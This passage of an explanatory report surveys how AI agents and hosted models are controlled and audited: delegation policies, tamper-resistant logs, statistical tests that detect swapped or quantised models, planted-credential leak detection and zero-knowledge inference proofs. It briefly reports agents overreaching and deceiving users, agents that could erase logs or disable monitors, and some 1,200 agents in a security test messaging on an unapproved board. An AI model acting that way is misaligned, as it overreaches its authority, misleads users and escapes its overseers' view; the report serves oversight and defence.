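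For the same reason, the agent must not be able to write to the log or hold its signing key. An attacker who took over an agent with such access could erase the evidence. NIST has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. The danger still seems to lie mostly in the future. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 incidents with elements of both overreach and deception by the agent, and five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs in any of the incidents, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, the collection covers only incidents that somebody noticed, and an agent that had erased its logs would be less likely to appear in it.

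With a sound log, an auditor can establish

- which calls the enforcement point received, and in what order
- what it decided and which rule it applied
- which keys signed the delegation behind each call
- that nobody has changed these entries since the last safe copy.

The log cannot show whether its entries were true when the system wrote them, or include calls that bypassed the enforcement point. According to Faisal, in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated during a security test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. A log of approved tool calls might not contain such messages, so an operator also needs records from the network and the operating system.

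A log also cannot show what a person meant. Existing cryptography can prove that a key signed an authorisation, but Surapani and colleagues distinguish this from proof that the key's holder understood and intended the result. If a user approves "sort out my travel" and the agent books a non-refundable flight, the user may have a fair complaint even if every signature is genuine. More cryptography does not help with this, so Surapani and colleagues suggest asking the person again before consequential actions, or proving formally that an action falls within the original instruction.

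In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and the company Strata, only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. Surapani and colleagues, who cite the survey, warn that industry surveys may reflect commercial interests. A complete log also creates a risk, since it can contain personal data, private documents and details of who may do what. Operators have to encrypt or leave out some of this, which makes a later investigation harder.

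### Seven requirements and two main gaps

Surapani and colleagues draw up seven requirements for controlling agents and compare them with ten families of existing methods.

| Requirement | What the system must do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Trace each call to the people and agents behind it | A way to do this across several organisations |
| Explicit delegation | State the permitted actions, recipients, period and purpose | A shared format that can express an ordinary task |
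| Narrowing | Ensure that no agent passes on more authority than it received | A way for a different system to verify this |
| Limits on combined effects | Limit what a series of permitted actions can reveal or do | Any method that measures the total against the task |
| Validity in time | End the authority when the task ends or the user withdraws it | Permissions that follow the task and not just the clock |
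| Runtime enforcement | Let an independent program refuse or change any call | A standard that sends every call through such a program |
| Tamper-resistant records | Keep evidence that supports an investigation | A way to connect the logs of different organisations |

The review treats runtime enforcement and limits on combined effects as the main gaps, but the two are at very different stages. Research systems such as Progent and CaMeL already enforce policies during a task, but there is no agreement yet on where the check belongs or how different products should support it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a commercial platform that the review examines, checks every call against the permissions that a company has set. Those permissions name actions and resources but do not record which user's task justifies the call.

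The review found no complete method for checking combined effects. In Tallam's example of the merged datasets, a check that looks at each call separately would approve every read. Spending limits are simpler because a system can add up the payments and stop at a total, but nobody has a comparable way to add up what an agent has learned.

Zhou and Zhang describe newer systems that fill part of the gap. Bounded Agents keeps a history of each session and rejects combinations of actions that its policy forbids. ToolFence limits how many calls an agent can make and checks where sensitive values came from. Someone still has to anticipate the harmful combinations, and an agent with 30 tools has 435 possible pairs of tools and 4,060 possible groups of three, before considering the order of the calls or the data involved. The guarantee in Bounded Agents also depends on the restrictions being adequate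 and on the system deciding on one action at a time. Deciding on actions one at a time may be hard to arrange when many agents work in parallel.

Not every deployment needs all seven requirements. For a single agent with a fixed set of tools inside one company, Surapani and colleagues consider identity and runtime enforcement essential, and logging important for compliance. The other requirements become urgent when agents create further agents or work across company boundaries. Two of the review's authors assigned the ratings, and the gaps it reports apply only to the publications it covers, so a product with unpublished methods could do better.

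### Proving that an agent kept to a policy

A company may want to keep its logs private but still convince a regulator or business partner that its agents followed a policy. A hospital's logs, for instance, would contain patients' records. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that the chain of delegation behind an action satisfied the policy, without revealing who was involved or what they authorised.

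Surapani and colleagues treat this as a research problem. Zero-knowledge methods already let a person prove a single fact from a credential, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. Chains of agents are harder to handle because several parties issue the permissions and each step narrows them. Some conditions are easy to express mathematically, so a proof can show, for example, that a hidden price was below $1,500. It is much less clear how to prove that a purchase served the purpose of the user's trip, because "purpose" has no agreed numerical form. Researchers also have to find out how much computation such proofs would need and whether a system could produce them quickly enough.

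A proof of this kind would cover only the records that went into it. If an agent made a payment by a route that the enforcement point did not monitor, a proof about the recorded payments could still be valid.

#### Whether the policy was right

Even complete enforcement shows only that the system applied the policy as written. Suppose the policy for the Tokyo trip sets a price limit and names the airline but leaves out the date. The agent could book a flight on the wrong date, and the enforcement point would correctly allow the payment. The log would be in order, and a zero-knowledge proof of compliance would pass verification.

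Mistakes of this kind are likely because people give agents tasks in ordinary language, which someone or something has to turn into precise rules. Using a language model for this saves work, but Surapani and colleagues point out that it is circular to let a model write the policy that is supposed to control it. An attacker who manipulated the model could then get broader permissions at the start, without having to break any rule later. Asking the user to approve the rules reduces this risk if the user can understand them.

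Some requirements are also hard to enforce. Shajari notes that writing a rule into a policy does not guarantee compliance if the system cannot reliably observe whether the rule is followed, and that many social and ethical requirements have this problem. For example, it is easy to check that an agent paid no more than $1,500 but much harder to check that it treated customers fairly, so a log entry recording that it did would be very weak evidence. A secret loyalty is similarly hard to check for, since a model could favour its principal through choices that the policy leaves open.

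The practical way to check a policy is to test it on cases where people have already agreed on the correct decision. Surapani and colleagues stress that such tests must count wrongful refusals as well as successful attacks, because a program that refuses everything would stop every attack but make the agent useless. In one of their proposed tests, an agent writing a research report tries to save it in a permitted folder and then tries to write to another folder. The system passes only if it allows the first action and refuses the second.

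## Testing from outside which model is answering

Policy checks and logs cover what an agent does, but they do not establish which model is behind it. A customer who uses a model over the internet receives text and a model name that the provider chose. If the provider does not offer hardware attestation, the customer has to judge from the answers whether the advertised model wrote them. Researchers have developed inexpensive statistical tests for this that need no cooperation from the provider. The tests can detect that two services behave differently, but they cannot identify the cause.

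### What can change behind a name

A provider can change four things without changing the model's name. It can serve different weights, such as those of a smaller model or an older version. It can quantise the weights to cut costs, which may make the answers slightly worse. It can also edit the system prompt, or change the serving software or its settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is.

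In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated topics. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt on 14 May without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. It responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, adding checks so that employees could not change them without review, and setting up a 24-hour monitoring team. Outsiders can now check the published prompts for suspicious instructions, but they have to trust xAI that Grok uses those prompts.

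Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 came from its serving software, where the company says three bugs overlapped. One put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. Users complained of worse answers, but Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline.

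Kimi K2's results varied between the companies hosting it. Its developer, Moonshot AI, published a tool that sends the same requests to each company and compares the model's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. The low scores that Karvonen and colleagues cite could result from quantisation, faulty software or the use of a different model.

There is some evidence that providers also deliberately sell one model under another's name, which did not happen in any of the cases above. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of companies that resell access to leading models. In that survey, 45.8% of the 24 endpoints tested (addresses where a company offers a particular model) failed an identity check. In one reported swap, GLM-4-9B, a small model with public weights, answered as GPT-5.

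### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models usually word their answers differently each time, so one answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it. A tester can instead collect many answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, and ask whether both sets could have come from one distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe such a test:

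1. The tester chooses a set of prompts. In the main experiments, the prompts asked the model to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages.
2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from the trusted copy and as many from the service, at the same temperature.
3. The tester compares the answers to each prompt in pairs, and counts the positions where both answers have the same token.
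4. From these counts, the tester calculates how different the two sets are.
5. The tester repeats the calculation 1,000 times with both sets drawn from the trusted copy, to find out how large the difference can get by chance. If the service's result is larger than 95% of these, the test flags the service.

The calculation in step 4 is

difference = average match within the trusted copy's answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

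Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 30 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from the copy and one from the service also match in 30 positions on average, the difference is 30 + 30 − (2 × 30) = 0. If they match in only 24, the difference is 30 + 30 − (2 × 24) = 12.

This test flags about 5% of honest services by design. With 250 answers from each side, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models altered by several kinds of quantisation and one kind of watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 examples.

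Many services return only text, so the tester has to compare characters instead of tokens, which weakens the test. It still caught every swap between model families, but it flagged an 8-bit version of a Llama model with 8 billion weights only 7% of the time, hardly more often than it would flag a service running the advertised model.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that nine companies advertised as serving one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta has published. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision model and the common 16-bit version. Eleven of the 31 failed.

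| Company | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Percy Liang, one of the researchers, disclosed that he is a co-founder of Together AI. The team did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

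Each audit cost less than $1, so a customer could easily repeat it on prompts from their own work. Some of the differences were large. Answers from Perplexity's version of the smaller Llama 3 model differed from those of Meta's original about as much as answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the original's, but different software settings could cause that too, so the result does not establish that Perplexity had swapped the model.

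### Small changes and partial substitution

Providers have the most reason to make changes that save money and barely alter the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried the available tests on such changes, and most of the tests failed.

Researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their quantised versions. In earlier research, similar classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. On the quantised versions, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. Exam scores were also of little use, since the larger Llama 3 model scored 78.2% on MMLU and its quantised version scored 77.8%.

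Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer. Its answers about its size or precision were correct less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could make it identify itself as another company's model.

Model Equality Testing had similar trouble. It flagged the quantised version of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It worked better on larger models, but when a service used the quantised version for only a fifth of its answers, the test flagged it about as often as it flagged an honest service.

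All these methods rely on text alone, which shows the tokens the model picked but not their probabilities. Quantisation shifts those probabilities only slightly, so detecting it takes many samples, and even more if some of the answers come from the genuine model.

Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to particular tokens. Cai and colleagues found these much more informative than text. But in March 2025, four of the eleven providers they surveyed returned none, and the others returned them for no more than the 20 most likely tokens. The values also varied with the chip and the serving software, even for the same model.

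Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test could reliably catch a determined provider, and recommended hardware attestation. A later version of their paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, is harsher and calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". That is too sweeping for later tests, some of which are much more sensitive, but a provider that wants to cheat still has ways to evade them.

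### More sensitive and cheaper tests

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get more information out of each answer. Their test scores an answer from the service by how highly the trusted copy ranks each token in it, then ranks that score among the scores of the copy's own answers. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread out evenly. An uneven spread means that the service behaves differently from the copy.

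The service only has to return text, because the trusted copy supplies the probabilities. Zhu and colleagues designed the queries to look like ordinary traffic, so a provider cannot easily recognise an audit and answer it with the genuine model. They report that the test detects quantisation, harmful fine-tuning and full substitution more reliably than earlier methods with the same number of queries. In a separate comparison by Wang and colleagues, the test correctly distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, but it also wrongly reported a difference for 2 of the 36 models when each was compared with itself.

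*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a way to monitor one service over time. The tester requests a single token of output, records the log-probabilities, and compares their averages with earlier ones. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

The later version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that random variation in production defeats log-probability methods. This doesn't contradict the result above, because the two concern different comparisons. A tester who compares a service with a trusted copy elsewhere has to allow for different chips and software. A tester who compares a service with its own past can average out much of the variation, although a harmless change of equipment might still cause a false alarm.

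#### One token per question

The cheapest method needs only the text of very short answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (July 2026) asked models to name a random number, colour, animal or city, or something similar. Like people, models pick some numbers more often than others. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 trials, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53.

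Bruckner put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models available through OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to many hosting companies. The 326,047 answers cost $34.44. For each question and language, the tester measures how far apart two sets of answers are on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no answers in common), then averages the results. If the average is above a chosen limit, the tester rejects the provider's claim.

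A stricter limit lets fewer substitutes through but rejects more honest services. The equal error rate is the error rate at the limit where accepting a substitute and rejecting an honest service are equally common.

| Questions (each counted once per language) | Queries | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

With a false-positive rate of 7.3%, a tester who checked 1,000 honest services would wrongly reject about 73 of them. That rate is acceptable for deciding which services to examine more closely, but much too high for accusing a company.

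The error rate is probably higher in practice, because these figures come from comparing two halves of the answers that Bruckner collected for the same model through the same mix of hosting companies. When the reference came from a different host, the chance of ranking a false claim as more suspicious than a true one fell from 97.1% to 88.0%. The trials also used different models as impostors, so they do not establish how well the method detects a quantised copy, which Cai and colleagues found hard to detect.

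Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of hosting companies that served the same model. In ten pairs, the answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. That cut-off is well below the typical distance between different models, which was 0.463, about twice the typical distance between two hosts of the same model. Exceeding the cut-off therefore doesn't show, as Bruckner says it does, a bigger difference than two distinct models typically show. The most extreme pair, Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of a small Llama model, did exceed 0.463, with a distance of 0.716.

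Bruckner also found that answers from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were as close to those of an open Qwen model as two samples from the same model usually are. Bruckner treats this as a statistical observation and does not accuse the company of anything.

The method does not work for models that always reason before they answer, because the test needs an immediate answer. Bruckner therefore left those models out.

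### Hidden system prompts

A test based on text can wrongly flag an honest provider. Many providers add their own instructions to a customer's request, which changes the answers even though the weights stay the same. A tester can sometimes detect these instructions from the bill, which lists more prompt tokens than the tester sent. Wang and colleagues compared these counts for 75 OpenRouter endpoints, and 44% did not match the model's official format. Some of these had hidden system prompts.

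To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues ran each of five small models with and without an added system prompt. The weights never changed, so a perfect test of the weights would have detected no difference.

| Added system prompt | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
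| About 50 tokens of customer-service instructions | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All three | 67% | 53% | 7% |

With only 15 trials per test, the percentages are rough, but the gap between AgentProv and the other two is large.

AgentProv, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, looks at which tools the model chooses rather than how it words its answers. The tester gives the model an ordinary task, such as scheduling a meeting, and offers it several calendar tools that would all do the job. Models acquire stable preferences among such tools in training. The tester sets 20 tasks, repeats each 50 times and calculates each tool's share of the choices. AgentProv then adds up the squared differences between the service's shares and the trusted copy's. It shuffles the two sets of choices 1,000 times to find out how large this sum can get by chance.

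Wang and colleagues tested AgentProv on 36 models. It distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarm when they compared each model with itself. An audit takes 1,000 queries and costs well under $1. As with Bruckner's method, results on pairs of different models are little evidence of whether it can detect quantised copies.

AgentProv was also fairly hard to fool. Telling a substitute model to imitate the advertised one did not help it avoid detection. A substitute trained on the advertised model's choices passed on familiar tasks but failed on new ones. Substitution escaped detection once the advertised model answered 40 to 50% of the requests. AgentProv is therefore only a partial reply to Cai and colleagues, since a provider could still save money on the remaining requests.

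Wang and colleagues then tried three tests on nine real OpenRouter endpoints. AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test two and Model Equality Testing one. Only the providers know which verdicts were right. Five of the nine endpoints showed signs of a hidden system prompt, and Model Equality Testing rejected all five. This casts some doubt on the 11 failures that Gao and colleagues found in 2024, because some of those endpoints may have had the correct weights and an extra prompt.

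Whether an alarm is false depends on what the provider claimed. If it claimed only to run certain weights, a test that reacts to a single space is too sensitive. But the serving claim also covers the system prompt, and a customer who relies on that part would want to know about a change to it. AgentProv's tolerance is a drawback here, since it might well have accepted Grok on 14 May 2025 because the weights had not changed. Running both kinds of test tells a tester more than either alone. If the text differs but the tool choices do not, a changed prompt is a more likely explanation than a different model.

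### The need for a trusted reference

To test whether a service runs the advertised model, a tester needs answers known to come from that model. If the model's weights are public, the tester can run a copy, although this is expensive for the largest models. The tester must also decide which precision and software count as faithful. Cai and colleagues used greedy decoding to run 100 questions through two models, at several services and on their own machines, and the outputs never matched exactly. Methods that check single answers have to deal with the same variation.

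Only the developer and its partners can access a closed model's weights, but a tester can still check a reseller by using the developer's own service as the reference. Wang and colleagues did this for nine OpenAI models offered through OpenRouter, and AgentProv accepted all nine.

Outsiders cannot check a developer's own service this way, because there is no independent copy to compare it with. Users of most closed models therefore cannot run the test that matters most to them. xAI and Anthropic were both running their own models during the 2025 incidents, so the official service used as the reference would have had the same fault, and the comparison would not have revealed it.

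An outsider can still compare a developer's service with its own past outputs. Log-probability tracking is the most sensitive method where the service returns log-probabilities, but Anthropic's did not in March 2025. Any test on text can also be used if the tester has saved old answers. Such a test might have raised an alarm in both incidents, but it would not have identified the cause, and developers change their services for legitimate reasons too. A comparison over time also cannot show that the service matched its description when monitoring began.

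### What planted credentials reveal

Someone can copy a customer's prompts without changing the answers, so tests of the model's behaviour cannot detect the theft. To detect it, the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts in Amazon's cloud. When someone used a key, Dragos could tell which prompt it came from.

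*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported on 19 November that attackers had stolen prompts from at least three hosting companies. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) dated the earliest breach to mid-July and reported that none of the three companies knew it had been breached until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and tried some of the keys within hours. Dragos believes they almost certainly copied real customers' requests as well.

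Some of the stolen requests used a zero-retention setting, under which the provider is not supposed to routinely store prompts or answers after processing them. The setting does not protect against an attacker inside the provider's systems who copies prompts as they arrive.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that resellers in one marketplace could read and keep the prompts that passed through them. A Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. Separately, the Chinese company MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and automatically opened some of them. It switched this off on the routes where it had confirmed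 the problem, and said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached outsiders.

OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems. It notified customers who might have been affected and plans to run tests like Dragos's continuously. Endpoints that lost the status will have to pass a check to get it back.

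OpenRouter did not name the three providers. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that one of them apparently offers only TEE-protected inference, but the identification rests on a social media post. If it is correct, customers should not rely on a provider's use of TEEs alone to protect their prompts, though the removal by itself does not show that the hardware protection failed.

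These thefts matter for the serving claim because three companies did not know what was happening on their own machines. A provider can likewise be wrong when it sincerely assures its customers that it serves an unaltered model. The thefts themselves are failures of confidentiality, and the use of a key does not show which model answered.

Another limit of planted credentials is that they reveal only readers who use a key or open a link. A thief who copied the prompts and did neither would not show up in Dragos's results.

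## Verifying individual answers by recomputation or proof

Statistical tests compare large numbers of answers, so they reveal little about any single one. A verifier who has a copy of the weights can check a finished answer by running the model on it again. If the weights are secret, the provider can instead supply a cryptographic proof with the answer. Recomputation takes little enough computation to be practical today, but a proof still takes many times as much as the answer it covers.

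### Rechecking a finished answer

A language model generates an answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. A verifier who already has the answer can give the model the prompt and answer together, and the model computes what it would have predicted at every position in a single pass. For a 500-token answer, one pass replaces 500 steps. This method, called prefill, is also how a model processes a prompt. According to Karvonen and colleagues, prefill often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation.

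Rounding still makes the verifier's numbers differ slightly from the provider's, so the verifier has to measure the difference and decide how much to accept. Some methods compare values from inside the model, and others compare the words it generated.

#### Fingerprints of internal values

For every token, a model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and uses them to predict the next token. TOPLOC, a method from 2025, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer. The provider packs them into a short code and sends it with the answer. The verifier runs the model on the same text and checks whether its own activations match.

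Activation-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues developed, shortens the whole list instead of picking out the largest numbers:

fingerprint = P × activations

P is a matrix of random numbers that both sides generate from a shared seed. Multiplying by P might shorten a list of 4,096 activations to 8 numbers. Lists that are far apart usually stay far apart afterward, so the verifier can compare the short versions.

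Neither method establishes that the advertised model generated the text. A provider could get the text from somewhere else, run the advertised model over it and send a perfect fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues therefore describe a fingerprint as evidence that an answer can be reconstructed, which is weaker than evidence of how the provider generated it. The provider would still have to run the correct model once over the text, which removes much of the financial reason to cheat but does little to protect a customer against tampering.

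#### Checking the sampled words

Token-DiFR, the other method from Karvonen and colleagues, checks the choice of words and needs no fingerprint. It relies on the way most serving software picks a token. The model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The software adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

total = logit + temperature × noise

The noise looks random, but anyone with the seed can reproduce it, so a verifier who has the seed can work out which token the provider should have picked. Suppose there are only three possible tokens and the temperature is 1.

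| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Token-DiFR score if the provider reports this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

The verifier expects the second token because it has the highest total. The Token-DiFR score is that total minus the total of the token the provider reported. If the provider reported the first token, the score is 2.6 − 2.3 = 0.3. Rounding could occasionally cause a gap of that size, but it is much less likely to explain a report of the third token, which would score 2.3.

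One score is weak evidence, so the verifier averages the scores over many tokens, capping very high ones so that a few odd tokens do not dominate. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.15. When the provider used weights quantised to 4 bits, at least one in 100 had a gap above 1.

The shared seed leaves a dishonest provider very little room to manipulate the check. Karvonen and colleagues compared Token-DiFR with a simpler check that ignores the seed and measures how improbable the answer is under the verifier's model. By adjusting the temperature, a provider with a quantised model could make the simpler check little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantised model.

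#### Results

Karvonen and colleagues tested both their methods on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using 2,000 prompts and several types of hardware and software. When the provider and verifier used the same specification and seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC used for backdoor detectors. Here it is the chance that a batch of tokens from an altered service scores higher than one from an honest service, and guessing would give 0.5.

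A verifier who wants few false alarms needs a stricter measure, so the table gives the AUC for the same model using only false-alarm rates below 1%. The KV cache in the third row is where a model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens.

| What the provider changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
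| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| KV cache quantised to 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

Detecting small changes takes thousands of tokens because an altered model usually picks the same token as the original, which leaves Token-DiFR with nothing to measure. It missed the temperature change completely in this test, although it caught the change when the verifier and the provider used the same hardware and software.

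Activation-DiFR gets some evidence from every token, including those that match. By the stricter measure, it scored 0.985 for detecting 4-bit quantisation after two tokens and 1.000 after four. It scored 0.506 for detecting a wrong seed after 16 tokens, about the same as guessing, which confirms that fingerprints do not check how the provider picked the tokens.

Fingerprints also increase the data the provider has to send. To detect the 8-bit KV cache with an AUC of 0.999, Activation-DiFR needed about 0.3 bytes per token when both sides used the same type of GPU and 7.25 bytes when the types differed. TOPLOC needed 0.6 and 32 bytes, respectively. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using Token-DiFR and Activation-DiFR together when the stakes are high.

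These results depend on which software the provider is allowed to use. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B correctly on Hugging Face software, the average gap was 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 for the 4-bit version on the verifier's own software. They left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this model, arguing that users have to decide whether such differences are acceptable. A verifier who accepted every correct implementation would need a looser threshold and would miss more cheating.

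#### A test of five hosting companies

Token-DiFR doesn't need a shared seed at temperature zero, because the software then adds no noise. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to check five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, while SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit version, which is what the company advertised.

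Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat format with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. As with statistical tests, a high score shows that the answers depart from the verifier's specification but does not identify the cause.

Checks at temperature zero can find honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for those requests. To check ordinary requests, the verifier needs the provider to accept a seed and disclose how its software picks tokens. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

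Even with the provider's full cooperation, Token-DiFR usually verifies a batch of answers rather than each one separately. A single altered sentence could go undetected because its effect is averaged over thousands of tokens.

### When the verifier has no weights

TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR and Token-DiFR all require the model's weights, so the developer of a closed model can use these methods to check its own servers, but its customers cannot.

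In refereed delegation, the customer leaves the recomputation to several providers that run the same job, and a referee settles any disagreement between them. Verde, one such system, uses special software to remove rounding differences between the providers' machines. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that this software slows the model by 58 to 98% on a single GPU and that at least one provider has to be honest. Refereed delegation therefore suits open models that many companies host, but it can't help customers of a developer that doesn't share its weights.

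Such a customer can rely on hardware attestation, if the provider offers it, or on a zero-knowledge proof of inference. For the latter, the provider publishes a commitment to its weights and then proves that the committed model produced the answer. The customer doesn't need to see the weights or trust a chip maker.

### From zkLLM to FlashProve

Proving an answer is easier than proving a training step because there is no backward pass, but it was still infeasible for large models until zkLLM appeared in 2024. zkLLM checks matrix multiplications with the sumcheck protocol, as VeriLoRA later did for fine-tuning. It uses a special lookup method for operations that are not sums or products, and a separate method for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls zkLLM a milestone for extending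 such proofs to models with 13 billion weights.

For a Llama 2 model of that size, zkLLM took 986 seconds to make the commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 18 days to prove, which assumes a separate pass for every token. That estimate seems far too high. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token. At that speed, the number of tokens that an 803-second proof covers is

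803 ÷ (13 billion × 30.2 trillionths) ≈ 2,045

One proof of about 13 minutes would therefore have been enough for the whole text.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster system. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and other institutions, and released it as open source. It works on a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, only some of which are active for each token. *Sable* gives FlashProve's proving time as 0.56 picoseconds per active weight and token, about a fiftieth of zkLLM's. Some of this gain comes from newer hardware, and the two systems ran very different models.

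Song reports that a FlashProve proof takes about 71 to 93 times as long as an efficient server needs to process the same input. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a range of 70 to 95. Both figures use this input processing, called prefill, as the baseline. Writing an answer takes longer than processing the same text as input, so the overhead relative to writing is smaller. The overhead is still too high for every request, but it could be acceptable for an occasional, very important answer.

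Anthropic suggests such proofs could be used for consumer products, for a company's internal security and for checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. A customer could also detect if a routing service had secretly switched to a cheaper model, or if an attacker had altered the text in transit.

#### The model in the proof and the model on the server

Like the proofs of training, FlashProve and zkLLM prove the computation of a whole-number or fixed-point approximation of the model the provider runs. On long texts, or when two tokens have almost equal scores, the approximation and the original model can produce different words, which leaves an honest provider without a valid proof for the answer it sent.

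Such failures can also leak information, because whether a proof fails depends on values inside the model that are supposed to stay secret. Song calculates that if one answer in a million fails for this reason, someone who sends about a million requests can learn something about those values.

*Sable* instead fixes every rounding step in advance, which gives an exact result. It needs 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per weight and token for a model with 32 billion weights. Its proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so a developer with secret weights could not use it.

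### FlashProve-Next

FlashProve-Next, which Liang Song published in November 2026, is meant to prove answers from the floating-point model that customers actually use. Song is an independent researcher, and despite the name the system does not come from the FlashProve team. It keeps the cost down by proving only a random sample of the computation:

1. The provider publishes one commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for picking tokens. It also commits to a limit on the rounding error of each type of operation.
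2. The provider answers requests as usual, while its software records the inputs and outputs of each operation.
3. When the answer is complete, the provider commits to this record. A hash of the record and the visible answer determines which parts the proof will cover.
4. For each sampled part, the provider proves that the recorded output follows from the recorded input, within the rounding limit. It also proves that a sample of the tokens followed the committed rule.
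5. The customer checks the proof on an ordinary processor, using only the commitment, the request and the answer.

Each check starts from the operation's recorded input, so rounding errors cannot build up across layers and the limits can be narrow. In tests on five models, none of about 1.8 million honest blocks of computation exceeded the limits.

Making the commitment is slow, but the provider does it only once for each set of weights. For Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights, it took 94 seconds. Proving that the commitment was well formed took another hour, and checking that proof took a minute. A provider that changes its hidden prompt must publish a new commitment and, in the current version, repeat the hour-long proof.

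#### Changes to the service

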